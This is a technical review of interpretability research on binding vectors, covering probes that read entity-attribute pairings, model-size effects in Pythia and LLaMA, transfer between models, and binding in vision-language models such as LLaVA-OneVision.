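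The random subspace shows how much the similarity contributes. It scores almost exactly 0.33, which is what the probes would get if they recognized every word but assigned half the facts to the wrong person, with three statements right out of nine distinct ones. The trained subspace does little better, though the comparison isn't quite fair to it because the Hessian-based score weights each direction by its effect on the model, while the trained subspace uses an ordinary inner product.

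The result on templates is already evidence of some transfer. Feng and colleagues find the subspace using only sentences about people and countries, then use it to match people with foods and occupations. The near-perfect score suggests that all three relations share binding directions.

### How much of the loss is due to binding?

Feng and colleagues report how often each content probe finds exactly the right words in a passage, but they don't count binding errors separately.

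| Text | Names | Countries | Foods | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

At least 15 per cent of stories contain a content error, because the food probe alone fails that often, and at most 36 per cent do, if the four probes never fail on the same story. Since 45 per cent of stories fail overall, between 9 and 30 per cent must fail through wrong pairings alone. Even if 30 per cent do, the probe would pair about 93 per cent of individual facts correctly, assuming that errors are independent.

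In Spanish, 74 per cent of passages fail exact match, and at least 42 per cent contain a content error. Wrong pairings alone therefore explain the failure in at most 32 per cent of passages, and possibly in none, so the lower exact match in Spanish is weak evidence that the binding subspace depends on the language.

Feng and colleagues say in one appendix that they chose the content probes' thresholds on paraphrased and translated text, but another appendix suggests that they used templates. If they used the paraphrases and translations, the content probes weren't trained purely on templates. The choice of thresholds doesn't affect the binding subspace. The results for a second model, Llama-2-13b-chat, are mostly similar.

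### Unusual word order

The stories may be easier than they look, because if a story finishes with Carol before turning to Samuel, a reader could pair each fact with the last person named. Feng and colleagues don't test this rule, but they do vary distance and word order in separate templates. Inserting a long description between a name and its country makes no difference. The probe also works on "Alice and Bob live in France and Germany respectively", where the rule would assign both countries to Bob.

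The binding subspace works less well when the countries come in the opposite order from the people. In these passages, Alice and Bob are friends, "the latter" lives in Germany and "the former" lives in France. Pairing the first person with the first country would always give the wrong answer here.

| Result | Matching by order | Independent guesses | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries right | 0% | 25% | 44% |
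| Both countries given to one person | 0% | 50% | 44% |
| Countries reversed, or another error | 100% | 25% | 12% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the subspace contains information about both order and the actual pairing of people with countries. When they require the two countries to go to different people, accuracy rises to 76 per cent, so the correct arrangement often has the higher overall similarity even when one country is more similar to the wrong person. The model itself can also perform poorly with this order. Given a sentence of the form "Alice, unlike Bob who lives in Germany, lives in France", it tends to name Alice as both the first and the second person, and prompting fails almost completely.

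### Reading a pairing and changing it

In the transfer experiment, Feng and Steinhardt inserted vectors from one task into another and found that the answers changed. Here the researchers leave the activations in the stories unchanged and use the subspace to test whether the pairing can be read from those activations. As with any decoding test, success doesn't show that the model uses the subspace to answer questions about the stories. The exchange experiments provide causal evidence only for templates.

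Reading is a stricter test than using difference vectors in one respect, because a constant offset between two kinds of text cancels in the difference vectors but not in the similarity score. If all the markers in stories were shifted by the same vector $c$, a person's score would gain a term that depends on that person's marker and $c$ but not on the country, food or occupation. A large shift would therefore tend to assign every country, food and occupation to the same person. The good results on stories suggest that any such shift is small along the binding directions.

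The probe can also recover the correct facts when the model's answer is wrong. When Feng and colleagues put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before each story, exact match for prompting fell from 0.93 to 0.04, while the probe's stayed at 0.55. They also fine-tuned the model to answer questions about Spanish text incorrectly. Prompting then scored zero on both exact match and Jaccard index, while the probe's Jaccard index fell only from 0.78 to 0.68. The probe's exact match fell from 0.26 to 0.09, so the fine-tuning disturbed the activations or the way they encode the facts.

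Gender stereotypes affect the readings more directly. In this test, a passage gives two workers' countries and then the gender of the person in each country, so the model has to connect occupation with gender through the country. *Cell-Based Representation* estimates from the original charts that prompting scores 1.00 when the genders fit the stereotype and 0.56 when they don't, compared with 0.93 and 0.83 for the Hessian-based method. Its own projection does better and is almost unaffected by the stereotype, but the researchers fitted it to passages that use the same template with different words. Feng and colleagues take their subspace from sentences about where people live, which makes this a harder test of its generality.

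### Later evidence from other languages and real documents

*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) also tests a probe trained on controlled English text on freer text and other languages. The probe decodes relations between entities, as in "The ball is left of the plane". It maps each entity to a point. The distance between two points indicates whether the entities are directly related, and the direction indicates how. A probe trained on templated spatial descriptions scores well above chance on descriptions written by a language model, including versions in Italian, Spanish and French.

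The result supports the idea that relational codes carry over between languages, but the method differs in ways that matter for binding vectors. Diego-Simón and colleagues list the entities again after the description and take the activations from that list, when the model has already read the whole description. They also find that new entity names reduce the probe's performance much more than new wording for the relations does, so part of what the probe learns is tied to vocabulary.

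They report that the subspaces for different subjects, such as family trees and metro maps, barely overlap. Their comparison uses the directions that identify the type of relation, so this result may not conflict with one subspace serving countries, foods and occupations. A model could use different directions for "mother of" and "next stop on line A" but the same markers to record which things belong together.

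*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* fits a projection on training documents from Re-DocRED, a collection of real documents with labelled relations, and uses it to predict entity and relation indices in other documents. Predictions are better for documents that resemble the training examples. This is evidence that the signal exists outside artificial text, but because the projection was fit on real documents, the test doesn't show whether one found on templates would also work there. The indices also follow the order in which the dataset introduces the facts, so information about position in the document could account for some of the success.

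### Closed vocabularies, few relations and short passages

The propositional probe can only find words on its lists. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that looking for concepts first and then binding them uses a proposition's structure, which allows new combinations. But the probe would still miss a country that isn't on its list.

The relations are more restrictive because the probe treats every country as a LivesIn relation. It couldn't distinguish "Carol was born in Italy" from "Carol lives in Italy", and it would probably treat a country Carol only dreams of moving to as her home. It also assigns every attribute to someone, even when the text doesn't. The stories avoid these problems because GPT-3.5-turbo wrote them around six compatible facts about two people.

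Longer texts would include more people, as well as facts that change. Feng and colleagues leave changing facts to later work, and reading the current state may require more than a better subspace. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.1-70B found no consistent record of the overall state at the final token after a series of changes.

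## Do binding vectors appear only above some model size, and can they be moved between models?

Binding vectors have a clearer effect in larger pretrained models, but nobody has established a size below which a network can't develop them. Networks trained only on binding develop a similar scheme, while some larger pretrained models show little sign of it. Researchers have inserted binding-related activations from fine-tuned models into the original model, but no one appears to have moved a binding vector between models trained separately.

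### The comparison across Pythia and LLaMA

Feng and Steinhardt ran the same intervention on models of different sizes from two families, LLaMA and the openly available Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI. They left out LLaMA-65b to save computation.

The experiment used each model's own difference vectors to rotate the indices of either the people or the countries in CAPITALS passages with three pairs. Accuracy is the share of answers that follow the rotated pairing, averaged over the two directions of rotation, so a high score means the intervention worked.

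The interventions became more effective as the models got larger, and only the larger models showed the binding ID mechanism. Feng and Steinhardt conclude that "every sufficiently large model" in the two families uses it. They give no size cutoff, so the claim is hard to refute, since a model without the mechanism could always count as too small.

### A model that fails the task can't pass the test

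A small model might do badly after the rotation because it has no binding vectors, or because it couldn't answer the questions in the first place. To see how much this matters, let $c$ be a model's accuracy without intervention and $f$ the share of cases in which the rotation takes effect. Suppose that the model otherwise keeps to the original pairing, and that its mistakes fall equally on the two wrong countries. The accuracy after rotation is then

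$$\text{accuracy after rotation} = f\,c + (1-f)\,\frac{1-c}{2}.$$

The second term is there because a model that ignores the rotation still gives the rotated answer by mistake now and then. The formula gives these values:

| Accuracy without intervention | Rotation never works | Works 80% of the time | Always works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
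| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

If a model is guessing, the experiment can't show how it binds. In the 80 per cent column, the score more than doubles from top to bottom, even though the rotation works equally often in every row. So if the score rises with model size, the reason could be just that larger models are better at the task.

Feng and Steinhardt also measured each model's accuracy without intervention, which allows a fairer comparison. A model whose accuracy is nearly the same before and after the rotation uses binding vectors about as consistently as it can, even if both accuracies are low. But this is hard to measure in weak models. At an unmodified accuracy of 0.40, a rotation that always works and one that works 80 per cent of the time give accuracies only two percentage points apart, which is less than the standard error of nearly three points on 300 answers.

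CAPITALS is also hard for a small model because it requires recalling each country's capital. A model could bind Bob to Thailand correctly and still fail because it can't reliably recall that Bangkok is Thailand's capital. FRUITS would avoid this problem because the answer is a word in the passage, but Feng and Steinhardt's comparison across tasks covers only LLaMA-30b.

### How many pairs can a small model recall?

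Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured this kind of failure directly in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*. Their prompts list entities, each with a one-word task, and then ask for one entity's task. The model has to rank the right word above 24 others, so guessing succeeds 4 per cent of the time. Pythia-70M was right 7 per cent of the time when the prompt listed only one pair. Intervening on its binding vectors would be meaningless because there is no correct behaviour to change.

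For models that could recall one pair, they looked for the number of pairs at which accuracy first fell below the midpoint between the one-pair score and chance. In the Pythia family, this number was 3 at 410 million parameters, 4 at 1.4 billion, 6 at 2.8 billion, and 4 at both 6.9 and 12 billion. Feng and Steinhardt's three-pair test uses about as many pairs as the smaller Pythia models can handle. But its scoring is more lenient because it compares only the three candidates in the passage. A model could therefore pass it and still fail the other test.

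The nearly flat Pythia figures also suggest that better recall doesn't fully explain the trend with size. If the rotation works much better in the 12-billion-parameter model than in the 1.4-billion one, the number of pairs they can recall is unlikely to be the reason. Accuracy on CAPITALS could still explain the difference, since it also depends on knowing the capitals.

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how well a model binds. Qwen2.5, a newer family, reached 3 pairs at 0.5 billion parameters, 10 at 1.5 billion, 24 (the test's maximum) at 3 billion and 16 at 7 billion. Across all the models, the median was 3 pairs for those trained with pre-2023 methods and 16 for the newer ones.

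However, in a second set of measurements on models of up to 3 billion parameters, the difference between older and newer methods wasn't detectable after accounting for size. Capacity in that set grew roughly as

$$K_{50} \propto N^{0.82},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $K_{50}$ is the number of pairs at which recall has fallen halfway to chance. Only three of the eleven models in the fit were newer ones, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference.

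This helps explain why later researchers found binding codes in fairly small models. *Mixing Mechanisms* reports its three retrieval mechanisms in Gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen2.5-3b-it, which are about the size of Pythia-2.8B. A parameter threshold for Pythia, whatever it is, wouldn't carry over to other model families. Size also doesn't explain the weaker results in the study of swapped boxes, where shifting the query and the keys had a much clearer effect in Gemma2-9B than in the larger Gemma3-12B.

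### Binding information in models that answer wrongly

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model has lost track of the pairing. Ravulapalli and Chadha illustrate this with a simple calculation. Suppose a model retains a pairing with probability $s$, retrieves a retained pairing with probability $a$, and otherwise guesses correctly with probability $b$. Its recall is

$$p = b + (1-b)\,s\,a.$$

With $b = 0.04$ and a recall of 0.52, the product $sa$ is 0.5. The model might retain every pairing and retrieve half of them, or retain half and retrieve all of those. Recall alone can't distinguish these cases.

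In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), Ravulapalli and Chadha give each Pythia model six pairs and train a linear classifier to predict the right answer from middle-layer activations at the end of the question. In the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, the classifier's accuracy rises over the course of pretraining and ends between 0.65 and 0.71, compared with 0.17 for picking one of the six listed words at random. In the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, accuracy does not reliably rise and ends close to the random-guessing level.

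These results look more like a jump between 410 million and 1 billion parameters than a steady increase, but where the jump occurs probably depends on the test. This test used six pairs, and Pythia-410M's recall had already fallen past the midpoint at three, so a test with two pairs might find the information in smaller models. The classifier also reads the answer at the question, after the model has had a chance to retrieve it, so it doesn't measure the markers on the words in the list.

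At the end of pretraining, Pythia-1.4B was wrong on 272 of 400 prompts, but a classifier picked the right answer on 225 of those 272. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, the classifier picked the right answer on only 75 of the model's 330 errors. In a related experiment, Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed the activations towards the classifier's answer whenever it disagreed with the model's. This raised accuracy from 0.32 to 0.75 at the end of pretraining, but slightly lowered it after 8,000 steps, from 0.26 to 0.24.

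A model of this size can thus have usable information about a pairing and still answer incorrectly. The directions in this experiment stand for particular answers rather than indices, so they aren't binding vectors. It isn't clear that the model discards the information at the last step. On the finished model's errors, classifiers trained on its scores for the candidate answers did about as well as classifiers trained on its final activations.

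The same tools could improve the comparison across model sizes. One could rotate the indices in a list and check whether the classifier's answer rotates too, even where the model's own answer is wrong. One could also use Pythia's public checkpoints to compare a fully pretrained small model with an earlier checkpoint of a larger model that has the same accuracy without intervention. If the rotation still worked better in the larger model, the small model's failures on the task couldn't explain the difference.

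### Networks trained only on binding

Training small networks from scratch removes much of this uncertainty, because the experimenter can make sure that the networks learn the task. Li and Webb trained such networks on their sequences of two pairs and a query, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". The real inputs are arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of about 20,000, with new pairings each time, so memorizing which words go together does not help.

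To swap the binding IDs, they intervene on the final entity, the one that serves as the question, and leave the pairs alone. They subtract the average activation there for questions about one pair and add the average for questions about the other. How often this flips the answer depends on the training data:

| Network and training data | Answers that flip |
|---|---|
| Transformer, any token in either role | 100% |
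| Network without attention, any token in either role | 100% |
| Transformer, each token always an entity or always an attribute | 44% |
| Transformer, vocabulary of five tokens | 23% |

The transformer has the same design as GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers and roughly 100 million parameters. It is smaller than Pythia-160M, in which the classifier found no reliable sign of a binding. The network without attention has about 35 million parameters. So, at least with two pairs, a hundred million parameters are enough for an index-based scheme if the network doesn't have to learn anything else.

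Li and Webb conclude that the diversity of the training data matters more than the architecture. With five tokens, there are few possible inputs, so a network can rely on regularities in particular combinations. When each token always has the same role, the network can use the token's identity to tell entities from attributes. Neither strategy needs an index that works for every word. The lower flip rates mean that swapping the average vectors has less control over these networks' answers, not that the answers are bad.

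Ravulapalli and Chadha provide behavioural evidence for the same conclusion. A transformer with 5 million parameters, trained directly on their task, learned to handle about 3.7 pairs, whereas extending their formula for pretrained models down to that size gives 0.14. They caution against treating the difference as a measured gain, because they defined capacity differently in the two cases and the formula has no meaning below one pair. Among the training runs that succeeded, doubling the number of pairs took roughly four to six times as many steps.

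### Why a larger network can develop the mechanism later

The trend that Feng and Steinhardt found seems to reverse in one of Li and Webb's experiments, which uses a different task. The network has to continue a pattern. After "dog pen dog cup key", the answer is "cup", because the third word repeated the first. After "dog pen pen cup key", it is "key", because the third word repeated the second. Li and Webb swap the two patterns' average activations at the third word and count how often the network follows the other pattern.

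One comparison on this task used a vocabulary of 50 tokens and two transformers, one with 0.53 million parameters in two layers and the other with 86 million in twelve. By the time the smaller network's accuracy converged, the swap flipped 96.2 per cent of its answers. The larger network reached 95 per cent accuracy much sooner, but the swap flipped none of its answers at that point. Its flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as much training.

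Li and Webb argue that the larger network has enough capacity to first learn a statistical shortcut that works for a small vocabulary. The smaller network can't represent the shortcut, so it has to learn the general rule from the start. This is plausible, but they compared only two networks, which differ in depth and width as well as in total size. They also didn't repeat the comparison on the binding task.

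This result is compatible with the trend in Pythia and LLaMA. The delay depends on a small vocabulary, since accuracy and flip rate rose together in the 12-layer network when there were 500 tokens or more. Ordinary text contains thousands of names and countries in changing combinations, which makes this kind of shortcut much less useful. Feng and Steinhardt also tested fully trained models, whereas the larger network's flip rate of zero was measured when it first solved the task. By the end of training, both of Li and Webb's networks had the mechanism.

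"Small" also means different things in the two studies. The network with half a million parameters can use all of them for one pattern task, while Pythia-160M has to use its parameters to predict every kind of text. Handling lists of pairs better would probably reduce its overall prediction error only slightly, so it may never learn a scheme that a much smaller, specialized network learns easily.

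For the same reason, these experiments can't locate a threshold for pretrained models. They do show that binding by index doesn't require billions of parameters. But training a network on only two pairs in a fixed format doesn't require it to develop markers that would also work for a story or a list of twenty items. Its two indices could also mean only "first pair" and "second pair". Li and Webb note that their networks on the pattern task reproduced only part of the mechanism known from large language models. They also say they don't know how the mechanism would develop with mixed data and further training after pretraining.

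### Inserting activations from fine-tuned models

Binding information is easiest to move between two models with the same architecture and starting weights. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied Llama-7B and three models fine-tuned from it. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on users' conversations with chatbots, and Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were fine-tuned on arithmetic problems. In the task, the model reads what each of seven boxes contains, in statements such as "The apple is in Box F", and must then name the contents of one box.

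In Llama-7B, they found 72 attention heads that could do the task as well as the whole model. They then tested the same heads in the other three models, replacing the outputs of the remaining heads with averages.

| Model | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 |

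Random sets of the same number of heads scored 0.01 or less. The identified heads work in stages. One group gathers information at the box's label in the passage, and another uses it at the label in the question to work out the right object's position. A third group passes this position to the last token, where a fourth uses it to find the object and fetch the word. All four models share these stages, though Goat-7B and FLoat-7B also use additional heads.

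To find out why the arithmetic models do better, Prakash and colleagues ran Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model on the same passage, then replaced the outputs of one group of heads in Llama-7B with those from the fine-tuned model. Replacing the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Replacing the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also raised it substantially.

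The larger improvement is weaker evidence about binding. The fine-tuned model has already found the object by the time the last group of heads produces its output, so the replacement more or less gives Llama-7B the answer. The heads that pass on the position provide better evidence, because Llama-7B still had to find the object with its own heads, and it could do so using a position that another model had computed. The two models evidently encode this information in the same subspaces, though Prakash and colleagues point out that they could have come to use different ones.

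This isn't a transfer of binding vectors, because the inserted activations came from the same passage and included whatever else the heads had computed for it, whereas a difference vector is averaged over many passages. Both models were also computing the same answer. A stricter test would insert activations encoding the position from a fine-tuned model's run on a different passage, and check whether Llama-7B outputs the object at that position in its own list. Prakash and colleagues ran this kind of test within each model but not between models.

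Moving difference vectors from Llama-7B to Vicuna-7B would also be simple, since their residual streams have the same width. Success wouldn't be surprising, because Vicuna was fine-tuned from Llama's weights and inherited its coordinates, so the two models didn't have to learn the same code independently.

### Maps between models of different width

Moving binding vectors between models of different width requires a map between their residual streams. Researchers have built such maps for other purposes, but no published study seems to have used one to transfer binding vectors. The evidence on separately trained models therefore supports only the claim that they use analogous mechanisms.

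General results on moving directions between models are partly encouraging. *VERS* (2026) mapped one direction from Qwen3-1.7B into larger Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion parameters. Steering with it made every model tested write shorter outputs with fewer paragraphs of doubt, though the researchers tuned the strength for each model. They also used a tool that describes the small model's activations in words and rebuilds them from the description. The rebuilt activations kept about 63 per cent of the variation in the small model, but only 33 to 39 per cent in larger ones. A single direction can therefore still work for steering even when the map loses much of the other information in the activations.

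Binding vectors would be harder to move than a direction of this kind, because pushing every activation towards less doubt can work even if the direction is only roughly right. A binding vector has to match one marker and differ from the others, so small errors could make the model confuse two pairs. Feng and Steinhardt also change the activations in all layers at once, which would require a separate map for each layer. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) pairs layers at similar relative depth, because layers at different depths behave differently. This would be a sensible starting point here because the order code in Llama2-7B is clear in the middle layers and tangled in the early and late ones.

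The right way to map a vector also depends on its use. A difference vector that one adds to activations goes through the map from model A to model B. A probe $w_A$, which turns an activation into a score by a dot product, needs the reverse map, as Sadeghi and Becker show. If $h_A \approx M_{B\to A}h_B + b$, then

$$w_A^{\top}h_A \approx \big(M_{B\to A}^{\top}w_A\big)^{\top}h_B + w_A^{\top}b,$$

so the corresponding probe in B is $M_{B\to A}^{\top}w_A$. The two rules generally give different vectors. Someone who wants to change a pairing in B and someone who wants to read one would therefore have to carry A's binding directions across differently.

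The text used to fit the map matters even more. Three pairs give only two nonzero difference vectors for the people and two for the countries, while a map between two large models has millions of parameters. As long as A's vectors point in independent directions, some linear map will send them exactly to B's, whether or not the models have anything in common, so success with a map fitted on lists of people and countries would prove very little. Sadeghi and Becker avoid this problem for truthfulness and sentiment by fitting their maps on text unrelated to either.

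Fitting the map on unrelated text has the opposite risk. A least-squares map reproduces the directions along which activations vary most, and markers for list items may account for little of the variation in ordinary text. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026), linear maps between five models, one of them not a transformer, matched an item to its counterpart among 32 candidates with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.97. But a map could reach that accuracy by matching the topics of texts, without capturing how a text pairs names with countries. Transfer could then fail because of the map, even if the models use the same code.

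A convincing experiment would fit the map on ordinary text that includes some lists, but none with the task's format or vocabulary. It would then put mapped binding vectors on the countries and leave the target model's own binding vectors on the people. If the target model's answers followed the mapped indices, and it gave the predicted wrong answers when the experimenter mismatched the vectors, the two models' codes would have to correspond closely.

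### Do large models converge on one representation?

Feng and Steinhardt speculate that large models may be converging on certain core strategies. Two model families trained by different groups use the same binding scheme, and it works better in larger models. They suggest that natural language and the way models learn from it may lead to these strategies, whatever the details of the training. If so, studying one large model would reveal much about others.

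As a conjecture about strategy, this has held up fairly well. *Mixing Mechanisms* finds the same combination of retrieval methods in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Li and Webb's results also fit the idea that data drives the process, since a network without attention responded to swapped indices just as a transformer did. However, although Pythia and LLaMA are separate families, both are transformers with rotary position embeddings, trained to predict text, so some of the similarity could come from their shared design.

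Convergence on a single representation is a much stronger claim, and the size comparison doesn't test it. It measures how reliably each model responds to its own vectors. Two models could both become perfectly reliable while arranging their markers in different ways. Suppose one puts the markers for three pairs at equal steps along a line, and the other puts them at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Rotating the indices would work in both, but the geometry differs:

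| Arrangement | Length of $\Delta(2)$ relative to $\Delta(1)$ | Angle between $\Delta(1)$ and $\Delta(2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps along a line | 2 | 0° |
| Equilateral triangle | 1 | 60° |

Rotating the residual stream doesn't change these two numbers, and they can be compared between models of any width without fitting a map. If large models were converging on one code, the numbers from different models should become more alike as the models grow. Comparing them would be only a first check, because a stretched version of the same code would have different lengths and angles.

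Known differences between models give some reason to doubt that binding vectors can be moved between them. In the study of swapped boxes, the Gemma models responded to shifts in both queries and keys, while the Llama models responded mainly to shifts in the keys. Chen and colleagues found that a linear map couldn't recover the full performance of a larger model from a smaller one's activations, even within one family. Models might still share a code for binding, which might be among the parts that do carry over. For now, other researchers can use Feng and Steinhardt's procedure on a new model, but they have to measure the vectors again.

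## Do vision-language models link image patches to words with binding vectors?

Binding vectors seem to link image patches to words in the one vision-language model that researchers have tested. In *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025) adapted Feng and Steinhardt's tests to LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Adding vectors to the image patches that show an object could change which letter the model matched to it. But the objects were always in the same places, so the vectors on the patches may represent only location.

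### How an image enters the language model

A vision-language model (VLM) of the usual kind has three parts. A vision encoder divides the image into small squares, called patches, and computes vectors that describe them. A second network, the projector, converts these into vectors as wide as the language model's word embeddings. If $\Phi_v$ is the encoder, $g$ the projector and $X_v$ the image, the language model receives

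$$t_v = g(\Phi_v(X_v)).$$

*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that these patch tokens normally go in front of the text. The language model then processes the patch tokens and text as one sequence. The number of patch tokens varies between models. In the experiments in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2-VL-7B turns each image into a 12 by 12 grid of tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels.

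Inside the language model, a patch token has its own residual stream, just like a word token. An experimenter can therefore replace the patch token's activations or add a difference vector to them, as with the tokens for a name or a country.

Two differences matter for binding. A word always starts from the same embedding, whereas a patch's starting vector depends on the image and includes information the encoder mixed in from other patches. Because the language model attends only to earlier positions, the vectors of patches placed before the text can't contain information from it.

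### The Shapes task

Saravanan and colleagues generated images of two 3D objects, such as a green sphere and a red cube. The text below the image reads "The green object contains item P. The red object contains item I." The question is which item the sphere contains. Answering it requires both the image and the text, because the text never mentions a sphere and the image shows no letters. The model has to link the sphere to "green" and "green" to P.

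This task is called Shapes, but it is unrelated to Feng and Steinhardt's SHAPES, which uses only text. The Shapes task has four shapes (cone, cube, cylinder and sphere), six colours, and randomly chosen capital letters for the items.

Their hypothesis extends the additive formula from two terms to three. The object, its colour word and its letter all share an index $k$, and each has its own binding vector:

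$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{object patches:}\quad & Z_{O_k} = f_O(O_k) + b_O(k)\\
\text{colour word:}\quad & Z_{C_k} = f_C(C_k) + b_C(k)\\
\text{letter:}\quad & Z_{I_k} = f_I(I_k) + b_I(k)
\end{aligned}
$$

When asked about the sphere, the model should find the patches that show it and choose the letter with the same index.

An object covers many tokens, so the researchers had to decide which ones to change. LLaVA-OneVision encodes several crops of an image separately, and each object appears in two of them, covering 5 by 5 tokens in each. Interventions worked best when they included both crops and a margin of three tokens on every side. They then changed 11 by 11 tokens per crop, or 242 in total, of which 50 cover the object.

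### Replacing objects, letters and colours

Saravanan and colleagues tested factorizability using activations from a second image, for example one with a yellow cone and a purple cylinder. They replaced the activations at the sphere's patches with those from the cone's, or the activations at the cube's patches with those from the cylinder's, and kept the text activations from the original run. They then asked the model about all four shapes. The table gives the log probability of the first object's letter minus that of the second's, so a positive number means the first letter was more likely.

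| Patches replaced | Sphere | Cube | Cone | Cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | −4.54 | −0.51 | −0.43 |
| Sphere by cone | 0.28 | −4.42 | 3.82 | −0.40 |
| Cube by cylinder | 4.14 | −1.68 | −0.37 | −4.09 |
| Both | −0.12 | −1.43 | 3.86 | −4.14 |

Without replacement, the model favours the sphere's letter by a factor of about 74 and has only a slight preference when asked about a shape that isn't in the image. A new object takes over the letter of the object it replaces, even though the inserted cone is yellow and the text still describes a green object. The model therefore doesn't seem to check the colour again when it answers.

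The replacement is imperfect. After the cylinder takes the cube's place, the model still favours the cube's old letter by a factor of four to five when asked about the cube, a stronger preference than it shows for shapes that were never there. The text activations come from a run in which the cube was visible, so they may contain a trace of it.

Replacing the letters also works as predicted. If the activations at P come from a text with B in the same place, the model matches the sphere to B. Replacing the colour words changes almost nothing.

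These scores rank the letters but don't show what the model would write. The mean log probability of the right letter is −9.29, which corresponds to about one in 11,000. Tokenization could explain the low probability, since many tokenizers have separate tokens for a letter with and without a space before it, but Saravanan and colleagues don't discuss this.

They also repeated Feng and Steinhardt's test of position independence. The right letter still scored highest at every apparent position, including shifts of 120 positions for the patches and up to nine for the letters and colour words.

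### Swapping the binding vectors

For the mean interventions, Saravanan and colleagues estimated difference vectors for object patches ($\Delta_O$), letters ($\Delta_I$) and colour words ($\Delta_C$) in the same way as Feng and Steinhardt. They used these vectors to swap the indices of the two objects, the two letters or the two colour words. Accuracy is again the share of answers that follow the original pairing.

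| Vectors swapped | First object | Second object | Random vectors, either object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Objects | 0.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Letters | 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Colours | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Objects and letters | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Objects, letters and colours | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Swapping the vectors for either the objects or the letters reverses nearly every answer, and swapping both restores the original answers. Random vectors of the same length have no effect, so the reversals don't come from disturbing hundreds of patch tokens at once. These results closely match Feng and Steinhardt's for people and countries.

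The vectors also transfer to new content. Saravanan and colleagues estimated them on frustums, pyramids, prisms and toroids in colours such as lime and azure, with lowercase letters. None of these shapes, colours or letters appear in the test, so the vectors can't depend on how the activations represent a sphere or the word "green". This is still transfer within one task, because both sets of images use the same kinds of scene and sentence.

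The paper doesn't give the number of images in the test. All the accuracies are multiples of 0.05, which would fit 20 cases per question, though a larger test could also produce these numbers. With 20 cases, a score of 1.00 would be consistent with a true rate as low as 86 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Twenty cases would be enough to show the reversals, but not to distinguish 0.95 from 1.00.

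### The object vector may be a location

In the text-only experiments, a difference vector could encode which pair came first in the text. If the image comes before the text, the vector on the patches can't encode that order, so the difference between the two objects' patches must come from the image. That difference is most likely location, because averaging removes shape and colour, and the objects were always in the same two places.

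Kang and colleagues use a simplified formula for patches that makes the problem easy to see. They write the vector of a patch at place $p$ as

$$x_p = s_p + P\,\psi(p) + \varepsilon_p,$$

where $s_p$ is its content, $\psi(p)$ encodes the place, $P$ maps that code into the model's space, and $\varepsilon_p$ is a small remainder. This has the same form as content plus binding vector. If the first object is always at $p_0$ and the second at $p_1$, the difference vector is

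$$\Delta_O = P\big[\psi(p_1) - \psi(p_0)\big],$$

at least where the patches enter the language model. Later layers may change the code.

A location code would explain all the results. While reading "The green object contains item P", the model could look up the green patches and store their location at P. When asked about the sphere, it could find the sphere's patches and choose the letter stored with the same location. A cone inserted from the same location in another image would carry the same code. Adding $\Delta_O$ would make the sphere's patches resemble patches at the cube's location, and the vector would work for objects of any shape or colour as long as the locations stayed the same.

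The test of position independence doesn't rule this out, because it leaves any location that the vision encoder has already written into the patches.

Patch tokens do contain information about their location in the image when they are inside the language model. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that linear classifiers can predict this location, most accurately around layer 12 in LLaVA-7B. Cui and colleagues studied five other VLMs and found that most of the information about where objects are comes from the vision encoder, which spreads it into the background tokens. Swapping just the tokens of two coloured squares between images didn't reliably change the models' answers, but swapping strips of background as well did.

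This may be why Saravanan and colleagues needed a margin around the objects. But the margin is only weak evidence for a location code, because the encoder could also spread shape and colour information to nearby patches.

A location can still be a binding ID, because it doesn't depend on what the object is and the model could use it to match the sphere with its letter. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) describes VLMs using locations in an image as indices, called position IDs. But the conclusion would be narrower, because the model would be reusing a property that every patch already has instead of giving each object an abstract label, and a vector measured on one pair of locations might not work for another.

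### No evidence for a binding vector on the colour words

The mean interventions support two of the three vectors in the extended formula. Saravanan and colleagues correctly predicted that swapping the indices of "green" and "red" would have no effect, because the sphere and P would still share an index. But the swap would also have no effect if the colour words had no binding vectors.

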